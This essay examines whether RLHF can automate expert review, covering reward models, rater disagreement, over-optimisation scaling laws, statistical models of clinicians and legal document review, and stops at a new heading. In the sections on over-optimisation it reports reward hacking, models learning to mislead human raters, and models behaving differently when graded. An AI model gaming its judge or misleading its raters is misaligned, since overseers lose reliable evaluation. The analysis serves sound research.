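# Can human-feedback training automate expert professional review?

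## How human feedback could turn expert review into a training objective

Expert review is a qualified person's judgement of someone else's work. It may be a verdict, a score, written criticism or all three. Lawyers decide which documents a court case requires, engineers read code before it goes into a product, scientists referee one another's papers, and physicians judge whether medical advice is sound. The work is slow and the experts are expensive. Attempts to automate part of it go back to the 1960s, when psychologists built statistical models of clinicians.

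Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is best known as a way to make chatbots helpful and polite. Developers collect human judgements of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those judgements, and then train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted scores. The same procedure can use expert judgements, such as a physicist's opinion on which of two papers is better. In principle, any review that experts can perform could become a training objective, though how far this holds in practice is an open question.

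A referee for a scientific journal checks whether a manuscript's data support its conclusion, whether the result is new, and whether the methods section leaves anything out. The referee then writes a page or two and recommends acceptance, revision or rejection. RLHF mostly uses a simpler kind of judgement, as if the editor had sent the referee two manuscripts on the same problem and asked only which one was better.

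### Judging like an expert and pleasing one

"Automating review" can mean two different projects, which people often confuse. One is to train an automated reviewer, a model that reads a manuscript and judges it as a good referee would. The other is to train a reviewed model, which writes the manuscript (or the code, or the medical advice) and is rewarded in training when a human or automated reviewer approves its work.

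An automated reviewer's errors do much more damage when it is used as a training target than when it is used to sort submissions. If it agrees with expert referees on 90% of ordinary submissions, an editor could use it for sorting and tolerate the mistakes. But if a model is trained to write manuscripts that the reviewer scores highly, training will favor any manuscript that gets a high score, and the undeserved high scores all fall in the 10% where the reviewer and the experts disagree. A reviewer's accuracy on ordinary submissions is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a training target.

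RLHF in its full form produces both an automated reviewer and a reviewed model. The reward model is a very basic automated reviewer that predicts how human raters would judge an output and returns a number. The model trained against it is the reviewed model. A single model can also be both, if developers train it to write referee reports and reward it for the reports that editors like. It may then learn to write reports that read well but miss errors in a paper's equations.

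### From comparisons to a trained model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set the pattern for most later work. They wanted to train agents on tasks that a person can recognise as well done but may not be able to demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. Their raters were mostly contractors with no special knowledge. A contractor read one or two sentences about the task, watched pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip, usually within three to five seconds. On a set of simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 such choices performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true score. The backflip took 900 choices and less than an hour of the researchers' own time.

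The procedure starts the same way with language models. The starting model writes two responses to a prompt, and a rater says which is better. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, lists other kinds of feedback raters could give, including demonstrations, scalar ratings, critiques and free-text comments, but most of the methods it covers take only the pairwise choice as input. Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons because people's comparisons were more consistent than their scores. But in expert review, a comparison reduces two pages of a referee's reasoning to a single bit, A or B.

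Developers then fit the reward model. The usual tool is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards that the reward model assigns to the two responses. The probability that the rater picks A depends only on the gap r_A − r_B, so adding ten points to every reward doesn't change it. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' Elo ratings giving the odds of a win. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula.

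What remains is optimisation. The model in training writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the quantity to maximise is

average reward − λ × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence term measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. It is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. The weight λ sets how strongly training penalizes this change. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from outputs that resembled the starting model's, and its scores are less reliable for outputs that differ greatly from those.

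Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback only at the start of training could go badly wrong. An agent that learned Pong from early comparisons alone sometimes avoided losing points but never scored any, so rallies went on without end. They fixed this by continuing to ask raters about the agent's current play. That is cheap with contractors. They estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. If a referee needed three hours for each comparison, the same number would take 15,000 hours. Expert review therefore starts with a shortage of the ongoing feedback that prevented these failures in 2017.

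### When 60% want rigour and 40% want novelty

Anyone who uses the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that all raters read the same scale, with some noise. Experts often disagree for better reasons than noise. Suppose that 60% of the referees in a field prize rigour above everything and 40% prize novelty. Manuscript A is careful and unsurprising; manuscript B is bold and loosely argued. Each comparison goes to a referee whom the editor draws at random, which is also how *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) models the collection of preference data. A wins 60% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.6 and solving for the gap gives

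r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The reward gap of 0.41 preserves the referees' split, since anyone can convert it back into 60 and 40, but optimising for the reward can distort that split. The penalised objective has a known solution, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses in its experiments: the trained model's probability for each response is proportional to the starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/λ). Suppose the starting model writes manuscripts of type A and type B equally often. With λ = 1, the trained model writes type A 60% of the time, which matches the referees' split. With λ = 0.2 the figure is 88%, and with λ = 0.1 it is 98%. A model trained hard on this reward therefore almost always writes the type the majority prefers, and the two referees in five who prefer the other type rarely see it.

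The penalty does little to prevent this shift. Moving from an even split to only type A produces a KL divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural), whereas experiments on reward optimisation have reached six to ten nats. More labels don't help either. Averaging over many reviewers makes scores more reliable when the problem is noise, but here it only estimates the 0.41 more precisely.

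The comparisons also don't show what kind of disagreement produced them. The same gap would appear if every referee mildly favoured A but picked the other one 40% of the time through haste. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a formal result that when raters want different things, pairwise choices alone cannot identify the types of rater behind the data, and rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Even more information is lost when developers who have several labels for one item merge them by majority vote, which *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes as standard practice. In the example, the vote turns 60/40 into a plain win for A. The best-fitting gap, previously 0.41, then has no finite value, so the fitted gap keeps growing until training stops or some other constraint limits it.

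With more than two manuscripts, a single reward scale can fail to represent the referees' majority preferences. Suppose one referee ranks three papers A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three referees prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle, and the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three papers the same reward, as it would if the referees had no preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports from earlier work that, in general, the best Bradley–Terry fit ranks options as a Borda count would. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how it fares on average against all the others.

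A lab that fits a reward model to a mixed panel of experts is choosing a voting rule, usually without meaning to. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares this to a hidden social welfare function and adds that it can give raters a reason to report strategically. A referee who cares about novelty and knows that the editor pools the choices might vote against a rigorous paper even when he thinks it is the better one. Professional reviewers, who have careers and schools of thought to defend, seem more likely to notice this incentive than contractors watching clips of a robot.

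### Why judging might be enough

The strongest case for automating review starts from the idea that judging work is easier than producing it. A reader can tell that a proof is elegant, or that a diagnosis fits the symptoms, without being able to produce either. If this is generally true, experts can train a model on anything they can judge, including work they couldn't do themselves, and a reward model can learn to review from examples.

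*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gave the argument its fullest early form. The research agenda, written mostly at DeepMind, rests on the assumptions that a model can learn what users intend accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues expected the method to extend beyond what a person can evaluate unaided, because agents trained this way could help the user evaluate the next, more capable agent. They acknowledged that success was not guaranteed.

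Two of Leike and colleagues' reservations apply directly to professional review. The first is that the asymmetry between evaluating an answer and producing one can fail when there are few possible outcomes, as with yes-or-no questions. A bare verdict is such a case, because an editor has to review a manuscript to check whether "reject" is the right answer. They argue that the asymmetry returns once the user also wants an explanation, since checking an explanation is typically easier than writing one. On that reasoning, an automated reviewer that gives reasons is a much better candidate for human-feedback training than one that only votes, although the pairwise choice leaves out those reasons. The second reservation concerns whose preferences count and how to weigh them against each other. Leike and colleagues put that question outside the scope of their paper and write about one agent and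 one user, but a journal whose referees split 60/40 can't set it aside so easily.

Leike has since defended the asymmetry, calling it a very general principle in the 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he conceded some counterexamples: encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and signing one's name is easier than telling whether a scribble is a genuine signature. But he maintained that the principle holds for academic research. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025) gives Sudoku as an example of a task much easier to verify than to solve.

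Sudoku is an easy case, though, because its rules settle whether a finished grid is right and the person who filled it in cannot hide a mistake. Checking is harder when the author stands to gain if a flaw goes unnoticed, because the checker then has to think of every place where it might be. It is also harder when the checker cannot test the work against the world. Judging a program by reading it may well be easier than writing it, but it is unclear how much easier if the reader cannot run it. Most referees are in that position, since they do not repeat the experiment.

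The claim gained new supporters when reasoning models arrived, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, released around the turn of 2025, owed much of their progress to training on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Optimists argued that this kind of training could also help with fuzzy tasks such as creative writing or business advice, though many observers concluded that it would not. Reward models for fuzzy tasks already existed, the optimists said, so developers could reinforce the chains of thought that led to high-scoring responses. DeepSeek had done this in a later stage of R1's training, using fixed rules to score reasoning problems and reward models to score general requests. The company judged helpfulness on the final summary alone and harmlessness on the entire response, including the reasoning.

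Sceptics answered that a little of this works, but that nobody had used it to produce gains on fuzzy tasks anywhere near those that reasoning models made on olympiad-style problems. Their deeper objection was that optimisation favours what looks better to the judge. With light optimisation, that is mostly what is better, but heavy optimisation gives the model habits whose only use is to raise the judge's score. Defenders replied that the reward model can keep learning during training and can reason before it scores. They also argued that someone who writes fiction badly can still tell a good story from a bad one, and would improve over a year of practice without anyone else's feedback. That is probably right about the first year, but it doesn't show how much further a writer can improve once the judge can no longer find faults in the work.

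Models have since improved at fuzzy tasks, but this does not settle the matter, because the progress can have other causes. A commenter on a 2026 LessWrong post, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, finds that successive models keep getting better at software design, which no program can check, and attributes this mainly to more training on tasks that programs can check. The commenter also describes grading by models against model-written rubrics (lists of criteria) as apparently standard practice. This is one user's impression and weak evidence, but if it is correct, a model can improve at expert work without learning much from experts' judgements.

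### What happens when a model trains too hard on its judge

The core of the sceptics' objection can be measured. A reward model is a proxy, which developers optimise in place of the quality they actually want. Over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher proxy score still means better work. Gao, Schulman and Hilton worked out where that point lies in an experiment at OpenAI, published as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which has shaped the discussion since.

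"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, because human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed. The scores from this "gold" model counted as the truth by definition. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, kept a tenth for testing, and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. They tracked the gold score throughout but did not use it in the optimisation.

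In both cases the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, flattened and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α measures the initial gain from optimisation, and β measures how quickly that gain wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to zero, no better than the untrained model, at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the decline came later and more gently. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about six nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about ten nats.

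Several details matter for anyone who hopes to do this with experts. With fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The KL penalty, the standard safeguard, worked like stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score reached at a given amount of drift, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. Gao and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 family, which they thought too weak to manipulate a proxy actively, and they advised caution in extrapolating to models that could. That advice carries more weight now because models have changed a good deal since 2022.

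Gao and colleagues also separated two ways in which a proxy can disappoint. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, selecting for a high score partly selects for luck. Under simple assumptions, the true gain is the apparent gain multiplied by the variance of the true scores divided by the total variance, a fraction that psychologists who study tests call reliability. If half the variation in referees' scores is noise, a paper that scores two points above average is on average one point better. This kind of noise shrinks the gain but never turns it into a loss, so it cannot explain a falling gold score. They attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike anything the proxy was fitted on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep favouring length long after extra length has stopped helping. In expert review, disagreement among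 reviewers makes selection less efficient, but the more serious harm comes from manuscripts of a kind that no reviewer has yet judged.

The paper points out a large gap in its experiment, which measures how far the proxy is from the labels but does not measure how far the labels are from what people actually want. The gold model was correct by definition, but referees make mistakes, and a proxy that reproduced their judgments perfectly would reproduce those mistakes too.

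Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of the curve and extended it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) examines methods that train a model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve fitted these methods too, with about half the error of a quadratic fit, although performance was measured by the share of comparisons the model won with GPT-4 as judge. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse.

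Aouad and colleagues conclude that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. They tested the part about comparisons with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, smaller proxies and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The fit was close, even after random noise had reversed a third of the labels, although for the smallest proxy the data did not show whether the gain followed the square root of the logarithm or the logarithm itself. The law implies diminishing returns from expensive expert labels, since a five-hundredfold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of the logarithm by only about 40%. A small set of expert judgements may therefore deliver a good part of the gain from a huge one, provided that developers keep the drift correspondingly small. Nobody has yet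 tested the law on human preferences, let alone on those of a divided profession.

No existing remedy is complete. *PIRA* (2025) sorts earlier ones into two groups: limits on drift, which leave some of the model's potential unused, and sturdier reward models, which it finds are often complex and hard to apply. The second group includes averaging several reward models or using their uncertainty to guide training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) argues that most such methods still let the model in training exploit the reward model's weaknesses. It proposes updating the reward model during training, much as Christiano and colleagues had done with fresh human labels. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that a high reward-model score is not enough and that developers must test the finished system on human judgements they have held back. Even those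 judgements may not suffice if, as has been reported, RLHF makes models better at misleading the people who rate them. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR conference blog, questions the evidence for that finding.

### Four questions for any kind of review

Whether human-feedback training can automate a particular kind of expert review depends more on the profession than on the algorithm. One factor is the type of feedback the model is trained on. A vote between two manuscripts, a score out of ten, a rubric and a written report capture very different amounts of an expert's reasoning, and a model cannot recover from a vote the reasoning that the referee had no chance to express.

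It also matters how closely the experts agreed. More reviewers will help if the experts differ by accident, but if they value different things, as in the 60/40 field, somebody has to decide whose standard the model should learn. Anyone who fits a Bradley–Terry model to their judgments makes that decision by default.

Editors want true and useful papers, but the signal they can collect is referees' opinions of papers. The more those opinions differ from the papers' truth and usefulness, the less an automated reviewer achieves by matching them, and the more a model whose work is reviewed can also gain by exploiting the difference.

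Finally, some expert judgments can be checked later. A biopsy can show that a pathologist misread a slide, and a failed test can show that a code reviewer approved a bug. Developers can use these outcomes as labels to find out whether a model has improved or only appears to have improved. There is no such test for a referee's complaint that a paper is unoriginal, or at least none that arrives before the editor has to decide.

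## Statistical models of clinicians and admissions committees

Psychologists faced the shortage of checkable outcomes in the 1960s. A psychologist at a suicide prevention centre, for example, judges how likely a caller is to attempt suicide by asking about earlier attempts and access to a weapon. He only occasionally learns whether he was right. If the centre had good records of what happened to its callers, a statistician could fit a formula to them to replace his judgement. The clinical psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between clinicians and such formulas in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, and the formulas were at least as accurate every time. Without such records, a statistician has only the psychologist's own judgements to work from.

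In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether a formula fitted to an expert's judgements could be more accurate than the expert. A reward model is much like that formula, since it also learns only from judgements.

### Twenty-nine clinicians and an admissions committee

Goldberg used judgements that Meehl had collected some years earlier. The 861 psychiatric patients, from seven hospitals and clinics, had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that produces a profile of 11 scores on scales such as paranoia and depression. Every patient had a clear diagnosis. Roughly half were psychotic, meaning out of touch with reality, and the rest were neurotic, meaning disturbed but still in touch with it. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists of varying experience used the profiles to rate each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.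 Many clinicians believed that psychotic and neurotic patients differed in patterns across the scores, which a simple weighted sum would miss.

For each clinician, Goldberg fitted exactly such a sum:

predicted rating = constant + w₁ × score₁ + … + w₁₁ × score₁₁

He chose the weights that best predicted the clinician's own ratings, without using the diagnoses. Then he compared the clinician's and the copy's ratings with the diagnoses. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the typical clinician's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical copy's correlated 0.31. The copy was more accurate in 25 of the 29 cases, and none of the other four clinicians beat their copy by more than about 0.01. The advantage largely held for new patients. Copies fitted to half of the profiles were more accurate in 86% of the comparisons on the other half, and copies fitted to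 only a tenth of the profiles were more accurate in 72%.

The gain of 0.03 is small, and it varied between hospitals. Goldberg marks three of the seven samples as uncontaminated, which normally means that the people who made the diagnosis had not seen the test results. The average copy did better than the average clinician in two of these samples. In the third and largest, with 181 patients, the average clinician scored 0.20 and the average copy 0.13.

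Robyn Dawes, a colleague of Goldberg's in Oregon, tried the method on the committee that chose graduate students for the University of Oregon's psychology department. The copy used three facts about each applicant: a score on the Graduate Record Exam, undergraduate grades and a rough rating of the applicant's college. Professors rated the students after two to five years in the programme. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) reports that the committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with these later ratings, while the copy reached 0.25 and a formula fitted directly to the later ratings reached 0.38 on new cases. Two of the three facts, each used alone, also predicted better than the committee. In *A case study of graduate admissions* (1971), Dawes concluded that the committee had made its judgements worse by trying to assess other qualities as well.

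That conclusion goes further than the data allow. Professors could rate only the students whom the committee had admitted, and most of those students had good ratings from the committee. A narrow range lowers any correlation, usually most for the measure that decided who got in. The outcome was also a matter of opinion, since it was professors' ratings rather than anything the students had published or discovered. Other tests avoided some of these problems by using grades as the outcome. Dawes reports that when students predicted other students' first-year graduate grades, the copies beat all 80 judges at the University of Illinois and 40 of 41 at Oregon.

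### Why the copy can do better

A clinician may rate the same profile differently on different days because he is tired or bored, or has just seen a much sicker patient. These variations have nothing to do with the patient being rated, so they can only reduce his accuracy. The regression averages them out over hundreds of cases, keeps the weight he typically gives each score, and applies those weights the same way every time.

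Goldberg made the trade-off exact with an equation from earlier research on judgement:

expert's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

copy's accuracy = G × Rₑ

Here Rₑ is the accuracy of the best possible weighted sum, and G is the correlation between that sum and the copy, which shows how close the expert's weights are to the best ones. Rₛ is how well the copy predicts the expert, and C measures whether the expert's departures from the copy tend to be in the right direction. Goldberg's averages were G = 0.68, Rₑ = 0.46, Rₛ = 0.77 and C = 0.08. The copy's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The clinicians' accuracy is 0.31 × 0.77, or 0.24, plus about 0.05 from their departures from the copy.

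So the clinicians knew something useful that the weighted sum left out. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, a later reanalysis of Meehl's data, found that the linear model fitted the clinicians' judgments less well than models that also accounted for the scatter of scores within a profile. Some of what looked like inconsistency was probably a real strategy. A neural network could also copy that strategy, which is one reason to expect more from a modern reward model than from Goldberg's equation.

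Later reviews support the general finding, with qualifications. *Determinants of linear judgment*, a draft meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), covers 259 judgement tasks with almost 320,000 individual judgements. (The version published in 2008 covers 249 tasks.) On average the judges reached 0.55 and their copies 0.64. The copies' advantage was larger when the outcome was more predictable and the judges were less consistent, and smaller when the judges had more expertise. But about four-fifths of the tasks came from laboratories, where the judges often had only two or three facts to weigh. Karelaia and Hogarth also calculated the copies' accuracy from the equation, and they warn that only tests on new cases can establish it.

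*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) gives figures that are more relevant to expert review. It covers only tasks that resembled real decisions and excludes studies in which the judges received feedback. The copy did better than the judge in 42 of 52 tasks, with an average gain of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.10. Correcting a subset of the studies for measurement error raised the overall gain to 0.23, so the uncorrected figures may be too low. But clinicians estimating patients' IQ from Rorschach inkblot tests beat their copies by 0.14 to 0.17, and a group of five students beat theirs by 0.19. The safer conclusion is that a copy is usually about as accurate as the expert, and it costs almost nothing to run once the expert has supplied the judgements.

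### Random weights

In 1971 Dawes gave the same explanation as Goldberg for the copies' success, that the equation extracts the expert's valid principles and leaves out the effects of headaches and boredom, but a year later he wrote "I was wrong". He had asked an assistant to build 10,000 models for each task, with weights that were random except for their direction, so that a higher exam score, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. Dawes also tried giving every fact the same weight.

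| Task | Judge | Copy of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Formula fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings, admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
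| Values of ellipses in a laboratory | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights beat the models of the judges in three of the five tasks, and equal weights beat them in all five. In the laboratory task, people learned to estimate the values of ellipses. The experimenters had calculated these values by multiplying the ellipses' features in pairs, yet a simple sum of the features still had a correlation of 0.97 with them. Equal weights sometimes beat the fitted formula too, which Dawes attributes to having too few cases to estimate the weights properly.

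Dawes's explanation is that a weighted sum does not depend much on its exact weights. Suppose the best formula for four unrelated facts gives the first and third twice as much weight as the others, and someone mistakenly gives the double weight to the second and fourth instead. The two sets of predictions still correlate 0.80. If he is right, the expert mainly contributes by knowing which facts matter and in which direction, and the copy does well mostly because almost any weighted sum of those facts with the right signs would. Dawes said only that this explanation may be correct, and he was not quite ready to give up the older idea that a model could distil an expert's knowledge.

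Dawes's shortcut does not carry over easily to modern expert review. His clinicians and committees started with a short list of numbers, each known to raise or lower the predicted outcome, but a scientific manuscript comes with no such list. A reward model has to learn from the referees' choices both what to look for and how much it matters, so the expert's judgements have to supply much more information than they did in Dawes's work.

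### How much agreement to expect

Goldberg could check his models of clinicians against patients' diagnoses. When there is no such record to check against, the obvious test of an automated reviewer is how well it agrees with experts, but the experts' own inconsistency limits that agreement.

Suppose that a single referee's scores have a reliability of 0.3 (an assumed figure), so that true quality accounts for 30% of their variation and random noise for the rest. The mean of three referees contains the same quality but only a third of the noise variance, 0.7/3 instead of 0.7. Its reliability is

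0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7/3) = 3(0.3) / (1 + 2(0.3)) = 0.56

The correlation between true quality and a score is the square root of the score's reliability. A model that measured every paper's true quality exactly would therefore correlate at most 0.55 with one referee's score and 0.75 with the mean score of three referees. Two referees' scores would correlate only 0.30.

Low agreement with a single expert doesn't show that a model judges badly, because the expert's noise alone can produce it. An editor who tests this perfect model against one referee per paper will see 0.55 and may well decide, wrongly, that the model is mediocre. Goldberg had a related problem when he tried to identify the best clinician without using the diagnoses. Agreement with the average of all 29 was not a reliable guide. Copies of clinicians who were close to the average were about as accurate as the average, while copies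 of those who differed from it were either much better or much worse. Knowing how closely a clinician followed a consistent weighted sum didn't help either.

High agreement can also mislead, because referees may share a mistake. Suppose that in the example, half of what the referees have in common is true quality and half is an unrelated liking for famous laboratories. Each then accounts for 15% of the variation in scores, and noise for the other 70%. A model that has perfectly learned the shared opinion, including the liking for fame, correlates 0.75 with the mean of three referees but only 0.71 with true quality. A model that has perfectly learned true quality correlates only 0.53 with the same mean, so anyone who picks the model that agrees more with referees will pick the biased one. Adding referees makes that choice look safer, because the biased model's agreement rises towards 1 while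 the other model's can never exceed 0.71.

Goldberg quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who warned in 1965 that if judges share misconceptions about the evidence, a model of them will weigh it wrongly too. In Goldberg's own data, averaging the 29 clinicians' ratings raised their accuracy from 0.28 to 0.35, which was better than the typical copy. Copying the average brought no further gain, because averaging had already removed most of the noise. Yet a simple formula that added three of the MMPI scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44. Noise cannot explain much of the remaining gap, so the clinicians as a group were giving the scores the wrong weights, and more clinicians with the same training would probably have given them similar ones.

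Researchers can detect such a shared error only by comparing the experts' scores with something other than the experts' own opinions, as Goldberg did with the diagnoses. Those diagnoses were other clinicians' judgements, but they were based on more information than the questionnaire provided.

### The professor with a broken leg

Meehl's 1954 book also contains the best-known objection to replacing experts with formulas. A formula might predict with great confidence that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The broken leg is rare and decisive, and the formula doesn't account for it, so the natural solution is to let an expert overrule the formula when such a fact turns up.

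Goldberg's study cannot test that arrangement because his clinicians saw only the 11 scores that the copies also used. Dawes acknowledges the same limit in the wider research. The comparisons he describes gave the clinician and the formula the same coded facts and left out anything that was hard to code or depended on meeting the patient, such as whether the clinician liked the patient.

Improving on a good formula by overruling it is harder than the example suggests. If a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer in 80% of cases, an expert who overrules it at random will, on average, spoil four correct answers for every error he corrects. To improve accuracy, he has to find cases in which the formula is wrong more than half the time. A broken leg easily meets that standard, but a weak letter of recommendation or an awkward interview may not, even if it feels just as important to the person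 who notices it.

The evidence on how well experts use extra facts is mixed. In several of the comparisons Meehl reviewed, clinicians had information the formula lacked and still did no better. Dawes's admissions committee could consider qualities beyond the three conventional facts, but he thought it had only a vague idea of what these were and no way to assess them. The selection problem in his data makes that case weaker than it looks.

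Karelaia and Hogarth give more reason to trust experts. Judges' departures from the copy were more accurate when they had to find or assess the facts for themselves than when an experimenter supplied them (C averaged 0.13 against 0.03). C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. Experts seem to use valid information that the researchers' equations omit. The copies still outperformed the judges on average in every group studied, but by less when the judges had found the facts themselves.

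All of this evidence is indirect. Goldberg and Dawes compared experts' judgements of whole cases with an equation's predictions. They did not test experts who could see the prediction and overrule it, as an editor with an automated reviewer could. An expert who overrules the formula only once in a hundred cases might do much better than one who judges all hundred from scratch, but their designs cannot show whether this is true.

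A language model that reads an entire manuscript has far more information than an equation with 11 scores, so its inputs will leave out fewer decisive facts. But those facts can still be too rare to learn from. If one manuscript in a thousand contains a figure copied from another paper, a few thousand comparisons will include only a handful of such cases. A reward model fitted to those comparisons may recognise the copied figure from its earlier training, but it is unlikely to learn from so few examples that the figure is decisive. A human referee who spots the copying can recommend rejection without having seen a previous case.

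## Document review in litigation

American litigators have used models trained on their own judgements for more than a decade. During discovery, before a trial, each side must hand over the relevant documents that the other side has requested. Lawyers may hold back documents protected by privilege, mainly confidential exchanges between a client and a lawyer. Somebody therefore has to decide whether each email and spreadsheet in a company's files is relevant and whether it is privileged.

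*Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) describes how much document review can cost. When the telephone company Verizon was buying its rival MCI, the US Department of Justice asked for documents about the deal. A team of 225 lawyers reviewed 1.6 million items in about four months, working 16 hours a day, seven days a week. The review cost $13.6 million, or about $8.50 per document.

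Keyword search is cheaper but can miss most of the relevant documents. In a 1985 study, David Blair and M. E. Maron had skilled searchers search about 40,000 documents concerning a San Francisco train that had failed to stop at the end of the line. The searchers believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20%. The victims' side wrote about an "accident" or a "disaster", while the railway's staff wrote about "the unfortunate incident". Nobody can guess every such phrase in advance, but a lawyer who reads one will usually recognise it.

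### How lawyers train the classifier

Technology-assisted review relies on a lawyer's ability to recognise a relevant document. A lawyer who knows the case labels a sample of documents as relevant or not, and a classifier learns from the labels and scores the remaining documents. The lawyer then labels another batch. These may be the documents the classifier is least sure about, whose labels teach it most, or those it ranks highest, which are most likely to be relevant. The classifier learns from the new labels and ranks the rest again. The cycle repeats until few new relevant documents turn up and a statistical test supports stopping.

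Continuous active learning is a widely studied form of technology-assisted review. In *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, Cormack and Grossman (2015) start with either a short query, a description of the topic or a single relevant document. After that, the lawyer's labels are the only input.

### Recall, precision and the elusion test

Recall is the share of all relevant documents that a review finds. Precision is the share of the documents it selects that are relevant. Accuracy is little use here, because if only 1% of a collection is relevant, software that discards everything is right 99% of the time.

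Lawyers can easily check precision by reading some of the selected documents. Recall also depends on how many relevant documents the review missed. They estimate that number with an elusion test, reading a random sample of the discarded documents and counting the relevant ones.

Suppose a review selects 10,000 documents, of which 8,000 are relevant, and discards 950,000. Its precision is 80%. The lawyers read 2,000 of the discarded documents and find four that are relevant, an elusion rate of 0.2%. Then

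missed documents ≈ (4 / 2,000) × 950,000 = 1,900

recall ≈ 8,000 / (8,000 + 1,900) = 81%

This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only four relevant documents. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 500 missed documents to about 4,900, so recall could be between 62% and 94%. If the lawyers read 8,000 discarded documents and found 16 relevant ones, the estimate would still be 81%, but the interval would narrow to between 72% and 88%. Even an elusion rate as low as 0.2% is compatible with a review that missed more than a third of the relevant documents.

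The interval accounts only for sampling error. If the sample contained eight relevant documents and the lawyer recognised only four, the review missed about 3,800 relevant documents and its recall was 68%. The test is therefore only as accurate as the lawyer's judgement of relevance, and other lawyers often disagree with that judgement.

### The Verizon documents, reviewed again

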